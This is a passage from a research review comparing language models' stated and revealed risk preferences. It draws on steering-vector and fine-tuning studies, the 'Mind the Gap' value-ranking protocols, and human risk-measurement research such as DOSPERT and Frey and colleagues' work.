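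Wang and colleagues trained on risky and safe options in a variety of invented scenarios. A vector that raises the probability of the risky option in all of them has to capture something general, and a general representation of risk is likely to also affect the model's answer to a question about risk. Kocielnik and colleagues took each own-choice vector from a single game, where a narrow signal about the number of cards is enough. These vectors did not transfer to the other game, which fits this explanation.

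Vector strength is a less convincing explanation. When Kocielnik and colleagues strengthened the own-choice vectors, the effect on choices rose to more than 100 units before the tasks hit their limits, while self-report stayed at 2 or 3.

Training could also create a link between a model's risk preference and its self-description that the original model lacks, as Kocielnik and colleagues suggest, citing Betley and colleagues. If so, accurate self-description after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model can describe a risk preference that is a by-product of general training, which is the case Buchanan and Foster study. The evidence from milder training is mixed, since Wang, Li and Chen's risk-seeking lottery training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a financial questionnaire by only about three points.

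Buchanan and Foster trained two Llama models only on portfolio menus, one to a β of about 0.0001 and the other to about 0.0045. Comparing how these models describe themselves would directly test whether narrow training explains the difference. If it does, their descriptions should be much the same despite their different choices, while two more copies, trained to the same values of β on many kinds of gamble, should describe themselves differently from each other. Training a copy to call itself cautious, without showing it any choices, would test whether self-description affects choices. Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest that its β would barely change.

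### How the permitted answers change the gap

The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers ask. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash yes-or-no questions about general principles, with ten paraphrases of each, and then gave them concrete cases where they had to choose A or B. For each question, they compared the share of yes-or-no answers that followed a principle with the share of A-or-B choices that followed it. For the six questions about risk, the two shares differed by an average of 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini.

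Part of this gap may not be a contradiction. A mildly risk-averse chooser can say that she is risk averse and then take the 12% portfolio in the example menu. The comparison can count this as a deviation, although both answers reflect her preferences accurately. A yes-or-no principle is too coarse to predict a choice that depends on how risk averse someone is.

Some of the general questions are also about people rather than the model. For example, one that Gu and colleagues print asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. A model can answer yes and still put money first when the prompt gives it the role of someone choosing a partner.

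*Mind the Gap*, from January 2026, shows how much the permitted answers matter. It covers 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two values it ranks higher. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other, and ranked the values by which ones the model's choices favored. They then correlated the two rankings, which gives 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

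They ran the comparison in three ways:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one value | Must pick one action | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one action | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, up from 0.2 |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

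Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the agreement because the researchers dropped those answers from the ranking. The remaining comparisons, where the model stated a clear preference, matched its choices better. When the models could also decline to decide the dilemmas, many did so in most cases, which left too few decisions to rank 16 values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model gives neutral answers to 95% of them, only six comparisons are left.

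The protocol also affects which models appear consistent. When models had to pick an option in both parts, agreement between the parts had no clear relation to general capability. When neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract part, agreement rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. A study could therefore report that self-knowledge improves with capability, or that it doesn't, depending on the protocol.

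Putting each model's own stated ranking of values into its prompt before the dilemmas did not reliably close the gap. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including the whole Claude family.

A portfolio menu is the strictest kind of protocol, because it permits only A or B. The logit gap partly offsets this, since a corrected gap near zero indicates that the model hardly distinguishes the portfolios. A researcher could leave out menus with small gaps before comparing choices with a questionnaire, and agreement would probably rise, as it did when *Mind the Gap* left out neutral answers. She would need to fix the cut-off beforehand, so that she couldn't pick the one that gives the agreement she expects. Adding "no preference" as a third option would measure indifference more directly, but adding options to a menu also shifts the odds between A and B.

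### What questionnaires and choices show in people

Psychologists use the balloon task to measure revealed risk preference and DOSPERT to measure stated risk preference, as *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* describes. The two measures agree poorly in people, so a mismatch between self-report and risk tasks wouldn't be unique to language models.

The standard reference is a 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues, who used 39 measures of three kinds: questionnaires about attitudes to risk, reports of how often people do risky things, and behavioural tasks. In Kocielnik and colleagues' summary, the questionnaires agreed with one another, but the tasks correlated weakly with one another and with self-report. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives average correlations of only 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to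 0.13 between measures of different kinds.

Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a common factor behind the measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounts for 61% of the variance their statistical model explains, and that people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later. Seven narrower factors account for the rest. One covers choices among monetary lotteries and another covers financial risk-taking, so even in people a lottery measure and an investment measure capture partly different things.

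Noise explains some of the weak agreement. A review of 358 measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found that people's results on behavioural tasks were considerably less stable over time than their questionnaire answers. This instability limits how strongly a task can correlate with any other measure. If people's results correlate at 0.5 when they repeat a task and at 0.85 when they repeat a questionnaire, the highest correlation to expect between the two is √(0.5 × 0.85), or about 0.65, even if both measure exactly the same trait.

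Logits from open-weight models don't have this noise, so random variation in the answers can't explain the disagreement that Kocielnik and colleagues found. But the human figures measure something different. Frey and colleagues compared people with one another to see whether those who call themselves bold also take more risks. Kocielnik and colleagues changed one model at a time to see whether its answers and choices moved together.

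The closest equivalent to the human study would compare β with a DOSPERT score across models. Buchanan and Foster collected only choices, so this comparison still has to be made, and their sample would be too small for it. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 across the seven open-weight models, or about 0.58 across all twelve, to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. If the link in models is as weak as it is in people, detecting it would take several hundred models. It would be more practical to measure both scores in one model under many roles and prompt wordings, which would show whether a prompt that raises the model's β also lowers the risk-taking it reports.
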